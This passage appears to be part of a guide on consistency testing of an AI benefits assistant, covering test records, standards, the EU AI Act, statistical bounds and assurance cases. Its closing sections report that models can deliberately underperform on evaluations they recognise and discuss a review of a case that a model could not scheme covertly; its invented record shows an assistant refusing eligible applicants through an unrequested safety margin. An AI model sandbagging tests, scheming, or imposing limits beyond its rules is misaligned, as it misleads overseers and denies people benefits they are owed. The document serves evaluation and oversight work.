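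The tester should write down the pass criterion before the first run. Suppose the assistant makes errors at 1,999, 2,000 and 2,001 euros and nowhere else. A tester who chose the criterion afterwards could decide that either decision is acceptable within 50 euros of the limit, which would turn every failure into a pass. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to specify beforehand what they are measuring and which aspects they exclude. If they change the procedure between runs, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

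### Enough detail to repeat the test

The record must identify the exact system tested. A supplier may give a newer model the same product name, so the tester should record the model's dated version. The tester should also record the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every application), tools such as an income register, and settings such as the temperature and the amount of reasoning, because the answers depend on them. If the supplier doesn't let customers set the temperature, the tester should note that.

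Copying all this by hand can introduce mistakes. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes software that keeps each check in a notebook, a document that combines explanations, code and the code's output. The software stores the versions of the model and data with the notebook, so an outside assessor can follow the reasoning and rerun the code.

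The record must include the full text of every source input and altered input. From a description such as "replaced words with synonyms", a reader couldn't tell that "Hierarchy of needs" had become "Ladder of necessities". The record should also give the metamorphic relation and explain how the tester validated it, including who judged the pairs and how often they agreed.

The record should state the number of runs, so readers can judge how certain the result is. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately. The record must also include every attempt at the test. If an assistant errs in 5% of runs, a tester who repeats a 20-run test up to five times and reports only the best attempt has an 89% chance of reporting a perfect score.

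Someone who repeats a test on a commercial model should expect similar rates but not identical replies. The supplier may eventually withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the test. The raw answers and reasons would be the only remaining evidence, so the tester should save them in full. Someone could also grade them again later with a better method.

If software or another model did the grading, the record should identify it and give its error rate. NAAIMES recommends checking automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

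### Failures and exclusions

Every failure needs a disposition, which is a decision about its cause and what to do about it. The assistant may be at fault, the alteration may have accidentally changed the input's meaning, or the grader may have misread the reply. The tester should record any unexplained failures as unexplained. A list of dispositions lets the auditor challenge a tester who blamed most of the failures on bad inputs.

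The record should list exclusions, including inputs that the tester removed, runs that timed out, and conditions that nobody tested. For each removal, the tester should note the reason and whether they had already seen the results. The record also needs a date, so that readers can match the test to the supplier's updates, and the name of a responsible person who can answer questions.

### A completed record

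This invented record tests the benefits assistant at the income limit:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For applicants with 14 months' residence, the assistant applies the 2,000-euro income limit correctly and gives a true reason |
| Pass criterion | At every income, all 100 runs give the required decision and a true reason. Fixed on 2 November 2026, before the first run |
| System | Benefits assistant 3.2, with the supplier's model version of 15 September 2026; system prompt 14 (full text attached); no tools; temperature 1.0, which the supplier does not let customers change; lowest reasoning setting |
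| Source inputs | Five differently worded letters, each stating an income of 1,200 euros (attached) |
| Altered inputs | The same letters with incomes of 1,999, 2,000, 2,001 and 2,600 euros and no other change (attached) |
| Relation | The decision stays "approve" up to 2,000 euros and becomes "refuse" above that |
| Validation | Two clerks separately applied the written rule to all 25 letters and agreed on every decision |
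| Runs | 20 for each of the 25 letters, 500 in total; no timeouts or repeated attempts |
| Raw replies | All 500 decisions and reasons, with times (attached) |
| Grader | A script read the decisions and a model judged the reasons. A clerk then read all 500 replies and found no errors by the script and 14 by the model (2.8%). The results below use the clerk's verdicts |
| Exclusions | One letter, removed before the runs because it gave "take-home" pay and the clerks disagreed about whether the rule means income before tax. Not tested: cents, irregular income, other lengths of residence, typing errors, other languages |
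| Overall result | Fail. The office will not release this version |
| Valid until | Any change to the model, prompt, tools, rule or group of applicants, and no later than 30 April 2027 |
| Date and responsible person | Runs on 4 November 2026; signed by M. Keller, head of testing, on 6 November 2026 |

These are the results at each income:

| Monthly income | Required decision | Runs with the required decision | Runs that also gave a true reason | Result |
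|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 euros | Approve | 100 of 100 | 100 | Pass |
| 1,999 euros | Approve | 16 of 100 | 16 | Fail |
| 2,000 euros | Approve | 15 of 100 | 11 | Fail |
| 2,001 euros | Refuse | 85 of 100 | 61 | Fail |
| 2,600 euros | Refuse | 100 of 100 | 100 | Pass |

The last part of the record accounts for all 212 runs that failed the criterion:

| Failure | Runs | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
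| Refused at 1,999 or 2,000 euros as "too close to the limit" | 169 | Confirmed fault: the assistant adds a safety margin that isn't in the rule. Ordinary code will compare incomes with the limit in the next version |
| Approved at 2,001 euros | 15 | Confirmed fault, cause unknown. The same repair should prevent it |
| Refused at 2,001 euros as "too close to the limit" | 24 | Right decision, false reason. The code will supply the reason as well |
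| Approved at 2,000 euros because income is "below 2,000 euros" | 4 | Right decision, false reason. Same repair |

The assistant made the right decision in 316 of the 500 runs, or 63%. That percentage means little on its own because it depends on which incomes the tester chose. With five incomes far from the limit, the same assistant might have scored 100%. The auditor can also see from the record that each set of 100 runs comes from only five letters, so other wordings might give different rates.

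### What the testing standards ask for

Several documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are relevant to these fields. In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow the standard or must do so under a contract or law.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 sets requirements for documenting software tests and provides templates and examples. TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification published in November, applies the 29119 series to AI systems. According to its introduction, test documentation for any AI system can meet the requirements of 29119-3. TS 42119-2 also makes 29119-3 a normative reference, so some or all of the content of 29119-3 counts as requirements of TS 42119-2. Testers who follow TS 42119-2 choose their tests according to risk. For the benefits office, the risk of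 refusing an eligible applicant would justify more tests than the risk of a clumsily worded letter.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, available in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is an international standard on formal methods, which are used to look for mathematical proofs like the one for the digit classifier that kept its accuracy under small pixel changes.

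Part 3 covers statistical methods, including metamorphic testing and CheckList, and is the most relevant to consistency tests. It was still a draft in mid-2026. Voting on it had closed by 28 April, according to ISO/IEC, and ISO/IEC listed it as under development. The December 2025 text from ISO/IEC (2025) may therefore change, but it already separates requirements from recommendations:

| Subject | Requirement in the draft | Recommendation in the draft |
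|---|---|---|
| Pass threshold | Set it before the assessment and justify it in the documentation | |
| Scope | Define and document the conditions the system is meant for, and whether the test goes beyond them | |
| Test data | Document and justify how the organisation selected, generated or altered the data, including any software it used | Make the two inputs in a pair differ only in the property under test |
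| Independence | | As far as practical, keep test data independent in meaning from training data |
| Perturbations | Test each separately where possible, and test meaningful combinations | |

Under the draft, the organisation chooses the threshold. An office that set it at 40% could call the assistant in the record robust, because only 37% of its decisions were wrong. But the organisation must also evaluate each part of the system's domain separately, against a threshold set for that part. If the office treated incomes close to the limit as a separate part, the assistant would fail, because 61% of its decisions there were wrong.

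American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the agency published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. The NAAIMES guide builds on that draft but doesn't cover how to interpret results. It mostly concerns what models can do and excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in a certain way. Consistency tests often measure how likely a model is to make a particular decision, but the guide's advice on versions, grading and exclusions is still useful for them.

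### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so it would probably cover the benefits assistant. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently on both throughout their lifecycle. "Consistently" here means maintaining that performance over time, not giving the same answer to two wordings of the same question.

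Another paragraph of Article 15, closer to consistency testing, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. Typing errors and a payslip that contradicts a letter would plausibly count. But Article 15 sets no maximum flip rate and prescribes no test. It only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Lost in Vagueness* criticises the Act for giving providers little concrete direction on how to show compliance.

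The rules on records are more specific. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. The list includes:

- the system's version and its relation to earlier versions
- the testing procedures and the main characteristics of the test data
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects, with a description of why the performance metrics suit the system
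- test logs, and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed
- relevant changes to the system during its lifecycle

Annex IV doesn't mention the number of runs, the grader's error rate or how failures were handled, so a provider could probably satisfy its wording with a much less detailed record than the one above.

The *Technical documentation guideline* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the Act by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, says that information on each test should include at least the date, the data version, the system version, the results and a signature. Elsewhere it asks for the minimum acceptable values of the accuracy and robustness metrics, and it repeats the Act's requirement that providers keep technical documentation for 10 years after a system goes on the market or into service. A model may well be unavailable for most of that time, which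 is another reason to save its replies.

In one of AESIA's examples, the provider of an automatic system for granting aid accepts slightly more wrongful approvals to reduce the risk of excluding a family that qualifies, and documents the reason and consequences. If the benefits office wanted a similar margin, it could allow approval at 2,001 euros in the pass criterion. It would have to do so before testing, and the refusals at 2,000 euros would still count as failures.

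None of these high-risk requirements apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. A system already in service when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. An unchanged benefits assistant that entered service in early 2027 would therefore have until that deadline.

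### When a record expires

A record describes one system under one set of conditions. If the supplier updates the model, the old results describe the previous model. Changes in who applies or how they apply can also make the results outdated, even if the software stays the same. For example, if clerks used to type up each application and people can now submit their own by phone, the applications will probably contain more typing errors and missing details than the old source inputs did.

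Changes that seem purely technical can also affect a system's answers. In another of AESIA's examples, the provider of a system that helps decide on employee promotions installs parallel computing libraries to make it faster. Such a change can alter the order in which a computer adds numbers, which is how batching changed some models' answers. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 recommends statistical tests after a change of arithmetic or software, to confirm that the network still meets its thresholds. AESIA advises providers to compare validation test results from before and after each update.

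Retesting everything is safest, but some changes call for less:

| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model | All tests, including the noise floor. Search again for fragile questions, since each model has its own |
| System prompt | All boundary and directional tests and a broad sample of the invariance tests; everything if any result shifts |
| Tool | Tests in which the assistant uses the tool, tests with the tool unavailable, and a sample of the rest |
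| Benefit rule | Tests at the old and new limits, after someone has checked every expected decision against the new rule |
| Applicants | The same relations on new source inputs drawn from recent applications |
| Grader | No new runs: grade the saved replies again |

After a repair, the tester should rerun all the tests, including those that passed, because results can improve on one relation while getting worse on another, as they did with GPT-4's forecasts.

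The office may not know that something has changed, because a supplier can alter a hosted service without notice. It could run the 25 letters from the record every week and investigate if the approval rates change by more than chance would explain. The draft of 24029-3 requires organisations to collect representative data regularly during operation and test against the original thresholds, at a frequency based on risk. A fixed expiry date also helps protect against gradual changes that nobody notices.

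### Publishing the inputs or keeping them unseen

Publishing every input lets outsiders repeat a test and check it for mistakes. But developers may then adjust the system to those inputs, or the inputs may end up in a later model's training data. Jöckel and colleagues list three key qualities of test data: being representative, having correct labels, and being unseen during development. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce the risk that a model has already learned them.

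Leaked inputs can make a model look less or more consistent than it is. If the model has memorised the answer to a source input but not to the altered version, it may get the first right and the second wrong for that reason alone. If it has memorised both answers, it may look consistent on this pair but still be inconsistent on new ones.

A tester can publish the claim, criterion, relations, method of generating inputs and a few examples, and show the full set only to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Before testing, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the input file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file. When the office retires the set and publishes it, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the original. Real applications would need further protection because they contain personal information.

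Alternatively, an independent body can hold the data and run the tests. NIST does this in a voluntary programme, initially for large models that work with both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Testing a hosted model still sends the questions to its supplier, so the tester should keep the expected answers out of the prompts and agree terms that prohibit the supplier from training on the prompts.

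The wording of the letters needs to stay hidden from the developer, but secrecy matters less for the boundary values. Anyone who knows the benefit rule can guess that a tester will try 1,999, 2,000 and 2,001 euros, and a developer who makes the assistant decide correctly at those incomes in every wording has done what the office wanted. To repair the fault in the record, the developer will need to read the five letters that exposed it. The tester can reuse those letters to check that the fault doesn't return, but should write new ones to find out whether the repair works for other applicants.

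## What the recorded tests can prove

Suppose the developer repairs the benefits assistant and the tester writes new letters for version 3.3. The tester rewords 200 applications without changing any facts and submits both versions of each. All 200 pairs get matching decisions. The record describes only those 200 pairs, but the office wants to know how the assistant will handle the letters that arrive next year. Using the test results to predict this requires an argument, which safety engineers set out in an assurance case.

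An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, evidence for the claim, and an argument that the evidence is enough. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) also requires the claim to be about a defined use in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is that the system is acceptably safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and car makers, hospitals and others followed.

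### Drawing the argument

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Each kind of statement has its own shape. A small case for the benefits assistant could contain these:

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | Harmless rewording does not change decisions |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Version 3.3; "harmless" means that income and residence stay the same; "does not change" means in fewer than 2% of reworded applications |
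| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the office can tolerate up to 2% |
| Strategy (the reasoning step) | Parallelogram | Argue from the tested letters to the letters applicants will send |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Applicants will not start writing differently before the record expires |
| Supporting goals | Rectangles | The five premises below |
| Solutions (references to evidence) | Circles | Entries in the test record |

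Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link a claim or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a claim that still lacks support. The arrows may not form a loop, so the office could not, for instance, use the matching decisions as evidence that the rewordings were harmless and then rely on that claim to argue that the matching decisions show consistency.

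No number of tests could prove that rewording never changes a decision, so the context has to define "does not change". Tests can support a claim like the one in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), where a company accepts a customer-service model only if, with 95% confidence, the model fails seriously in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes.

Drawing an argument this way mainly helps a reader find the step to question. As the Safety-Critical Systems Club points out, it does not make the argument true.

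### Five premises

For the benefits assistant, that step is the strategy. The move from tested letters to future ones works only if five premises hold:

| Premise | Objection | Evidence that would answer it | Record fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested rewordings represent the ones applicants use | A language model wrote them, and applicants write differently | A count of how recent applicants worded their letters | Source inputs, altered inputs, exclusions |
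| The rewordings were harmless | Some changed a fact, so the decision should have changed | Clerks' separate decisions on both versions of each letter | Relation, validation |
| The grading is sound | The grader missed some changed decisions | A person's verdicts on a sample, including pairs graded as matching | Grader, raw replies |
| The tests are independent enough | Many letters share a template, so they pass or fail together | The number of templates, and how alike their results were in earlier tests | Source inputs, runs |
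| The deployed assistant is the tested one | The supplier has changed the model since | Version details from the test and the live service, and weekly reruns | System, valid until |

The second premise needs checking even when every test passes. If a rewording accidentally changed "1,850 euros" to "2,850 euros" and the assistant approved both versions, the tester would record a pass, even though a correct assistant would have answered the two versions differently and failed the test. An assistant can also easily pass every test if the rewordings change only a comma.

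The effect of grading errors can be calculated. For example, if a check on deliberately mismatched replies shows that the grader misses one changed decision in five, dividing any limit on the rate of detected changes by 0.8 gives a limit on the rate of actual changes.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also ties evidence to the exact configuration tested, so the last premise fails once the record has expired. The first and fourth premises need more statistics.

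### What 200 clean tests show

Suppose rewording changes the decision for a share $p$ of applications. The probability that 200 independent tests reveal no change is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.0149$$

so the 95% upper bound is about 1.5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. A quick approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of tests.

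The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. It also includes disagreements caused by chance rather than rewording. But for an office with 400,000 applications a year, 1.5% is about 6,000 people. Establishing a bound of 1% takes 299 tests with no disagreements, and a bound of 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

A clean result is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for 520 tests of whether a model produces harmful output. If someone is unsure whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result should cut their odds on the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by less than a quarter, because a clean result was likely either way. Similarly, an assistant that changes 1% of its decisions has a 13% chance of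 passing all 200 tests.

The 1.5% bound also applies only to letters drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Suppose the assistant changes its decision whenever someone rewords a letter an applicant dictated into a phone, and the tester included no dictated letters. All 200 tests could pass. If 30% of next year's letters are dictated, the failure rate could be 30%, and a million more tests of typed letters wouldn't reveal it. Kaur makes the general point that passing every test puts no limit on failures in use without an assumption that links the tested inputs to those in use.

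She also found that prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmarks imitate people trying to cause harm, so they should differ from ordinary queries, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### Two hundred letters from twenty templates

Suppose the tester made the 200 pairs from 20 templates, filling each with ten different sets of names and figures. Letters from one template, like repeated runs of one application, add less information than unrelated letters would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group of perfectly correlated results counts as a single observation. If the results within each template were perfectly correlated, the tester would have only 20 observations, and the upper bound would be $1-0.05^{1/20}$, or 13.9%.

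The truth usually lies in between. The formula given earlier for grouped runs is only approximate here, and Kaur warns against putting its result into the exact calculation for independent tests. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from one template to another. For 200 clean tests from 20 templates, that model gives these bounds:

| Correlation between results from one template | 95% upper bound |
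|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 13.9% |

With any correlation from 0.1 upwards, the tests no longer support the claim of fewer than 2%.

When every test passes, the tester can't determine which row applies, because there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation. The tester has to take the correlation from an earlier test that produced failures, or assume a cautious value. Ordinary standard errors don't help, because with no failures they are zero, even after adjustment for groups, as if the assistant were certainly perfect. With some failures, the usual adjustment still needs about 50 groups, according to *GYROval* (2026), and understates the uncertainty with fewer. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. It is easier to write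 more templates. Two hundred letters by 200 different people would avoid most of the problem.

The record also has to make clear what counts as one test. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, an early model. Testers flagged 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) for harmful replies, but they had collected five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The description doesn't give the number of harmful replies, so nobody can calculate the share of replies that were harmful, which is what matters to users.

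### From test results to a failure rate in use

Testers choose boundary and corner-case tests to cause failures, so the failure rate on these tests doesn't show how often the system will fail in use. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which estimates how the system will perform in use.

Counting faults doesn't show how often a system will fail, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In a classic study of nine large IBM products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

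To get a failure rate from boundary tests, the tester needs an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. If a share $w_k$ of applications belongs to group $k$, and the assistant fails on a share $f_k$ of that group, the overall failure rate is

$$\sum_k w_k f_k$$

In the record for version 3.2, the assistant got 37% of decisions wrong. With invented figures for how many applicants have each income, the rate in use looks very different:

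| Monthly income | Wrong decisions in the test | Share of applicants | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 euros | 84% | 0.2% | 0.17 points |
| 2,000 euros | 85% | 1.0% | 0.85 points |
| 2,001 euros | 15% | 0.2% | 0.03 points |
| All others | 0% | 98.6% | 0 |

The total is just over 1%. But the last row assumes that everyone else gets decisions as reliable as those at 1,200 and 2,600 euros, even though the tester never tried an income between 1,200 and 1,999. If 3% of applicants earn from 1,900 to 1,998 euros and the assistant wrongly refuses half of them, the true rate is about 2.5%. Reweighting can correct for testing some groups too often, but it needs at least some results from every group.

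The shares are uncertain too. The office can estimate them from a log of past applications by counting how many fall into each group. When the log is short, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends using a range of possible shares in the calculation. If between 0.5% and 2% of applicants earn exactly 2,000 euros, the total in the table ranges from 0.6% to 1.9%.

The profile, or the mix of questions users ask, can matter more than the choice of model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions were of the first kind, about 87% of the answers would be correct, compared with about 59% for the opposite mix. These mixes are hypothetical. The study had no usage data, so it based its own profile on the sizes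 of the benchmarks.

Zhao separates how often a kind of case occurs from how people word cases of that kind, and testers need an operational profile, a description of what occurs in actual use, that covers both. The 76-point swing that Sclar and colleagues found shows that formatting can matter a great deal, but not how often users choose the formats that cause trouble. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines an operational profile with measurements of how likely a classifier is to err on slight variations of an input. The method gives the probability of an error on the next input, which assessors can compare with a target in an assurance case.

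Some inputs will always fall outside the tested range. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, propose counting every one of them as a failure. Their example is a car component that may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs on German roads. With 100,000 test images and a required confidence of 99.99%, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign the sign. If that accounts for 0.05% of use, the tests have to show a rate of about 0.15% instead. In general,

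$$p \leq p_{\text{test}}(1-p_{\text{out}})+p_{\text{out}}$$

where $p_{\text{test}}$ is the bound from testing and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share of use outside the tested range. That share usually rests partly on expert judgement, so the estimate should be pessimistic.

These allowances add up. The 200 clean tests from 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, give a bound of 2.1%. If the grader misses a fifth of changed decisions, the bound rises to 2.7%. If 0.5% of letters are also in languages nobody tested, it reaches 3.1%. The office's claim then fails, even though the tester has seen no changed decisions.

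### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have also taken up safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues argue that these cases have departed from the practice they borrow from. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Advocates justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.
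2. In those industries, engineers begin the case when design begins and maintain it until they retire the system. It records the hazards they identified, what they did about each one, and the risk that remains.
3. Cases for frontier AI mostly argue, once the model exists, that it is safe to release because tests did not find dangerous behaviour.
4. The record of other industries therefore gives little support to safety cases of this kind.

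They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test whether an engine survives hitting a bird, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design.

Some AI researchers reject safety cases altogether. Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could stop testing after making one compelling case. The reply is that military safety assessments continue until the equipment is retired.

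The second and third steps seem right as descriptions, although Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some AI papers do discuss earlier stages of development. The argument shows that these cases leave out useful evidence, not that their conclusions are wrong. It is also hard for a customer to act on. The benefits office can't document how its supplier trained the model, but it can record its own design decisions. For example, moving the income comparison into ordinary code removes the risk that the model will get it wrong, which supports a claim better than another hundred tests of whether the model can compare two numbers.

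In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Much of DeepMind's evidence came from tests of whether the model could act stealthily and understand its own situation. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

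The reviewers asked whether the tasks measured the right abilities, whether the model reliably did badly on them, and whether that would carry over to real use. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. The stealth tests were also similar to one another, so they provided less independent evidence than their number suggested. The reviewers chose not to report a numerical strength for the evidence because the estimates would have been too subjective and the results overlapped.

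The case also did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, so a reader couldn't tell whether the tested system was the deployed one. Several cited papers supported weaker claims than the ones they were cited for. The reviewers judged the case as a basis for a release decision, although they had little contact with DeepMind and did not know whether the company had used it that way.

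### Passing because of the test

A system can pass because its developer tuned it to the test, even if the developer never read the letters. Suppose the developer submits 20 versions of the assistant, each of which changes 1% of its decisions, and releases one that passes all 200 tests. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 94%. The 1.5% bound assumes a single attempt, so it doesn't apply to the released version.

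After choosing a version, the developer should run it once on new letters that played no part in the choice. If the assistant changes no decisions on the old letters but changes nine on 200 new ones, the office should use the second result. If the developer then uses the new letters to choose between versions, the next test will need different letters. Kaur recommends that developers also report the gap between results on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input.

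A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations they recognise, and 200 tidy pairs of letters would be easy to recognise. The tester can remove some clues by taking real applications from closed cases, changing the names, and sending them through the same channel as live ones. The office can also compare the assistant's approval rates for similar applicants in tests and in daily use.

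Kaur also recommends a positive control, a system known to have the fault, to show that the test can detect it. For example, the tester could instruct a copy of the assistant to refuse anyone who mentions residence before income. If the 200 tests don't expose that copy, a clean result for the real assistant means little. But a model that hides a fault during tests could still pass a test that exposes the copy. Barrett and colleagues raised the same objection to DeepMind's case, which did not prove that the model wasn't holding back. They conclude that where a failure could cause severe harm, tests of behaviour alone cannot give enough assurance, and reviewers also need evidence about how the developer built and oversees the system.

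### Writers who expect the system to pass

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it an accident waiting to happen in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. Passages from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* describe a safety case that was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review blamed the use of safety cases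 for a "culture of paper safety".

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, responds by changing the process rather than introducing a new notation. In his method, the writers look for ways the system may be unsafe, and they start writing the case before the system is finished. Barrett and colleagues did something similar as outsiders by writing counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion.

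For the benefits office, a counter-case would start from the claim that harmless rewording does change decisions. The office could assign the work to a clerk who had no part in choosing the assistant, and give that clerk the raw replies and time to write new letters. The clerk might begin with the kinds of letters least like the tested ones, such as those that applicants dictate or write in a second language. If the clerk finds a changed decision, the office has to revise its claim. If not, the record should describe what the clerk tried, so that an auditor can judge how thorough the search was.
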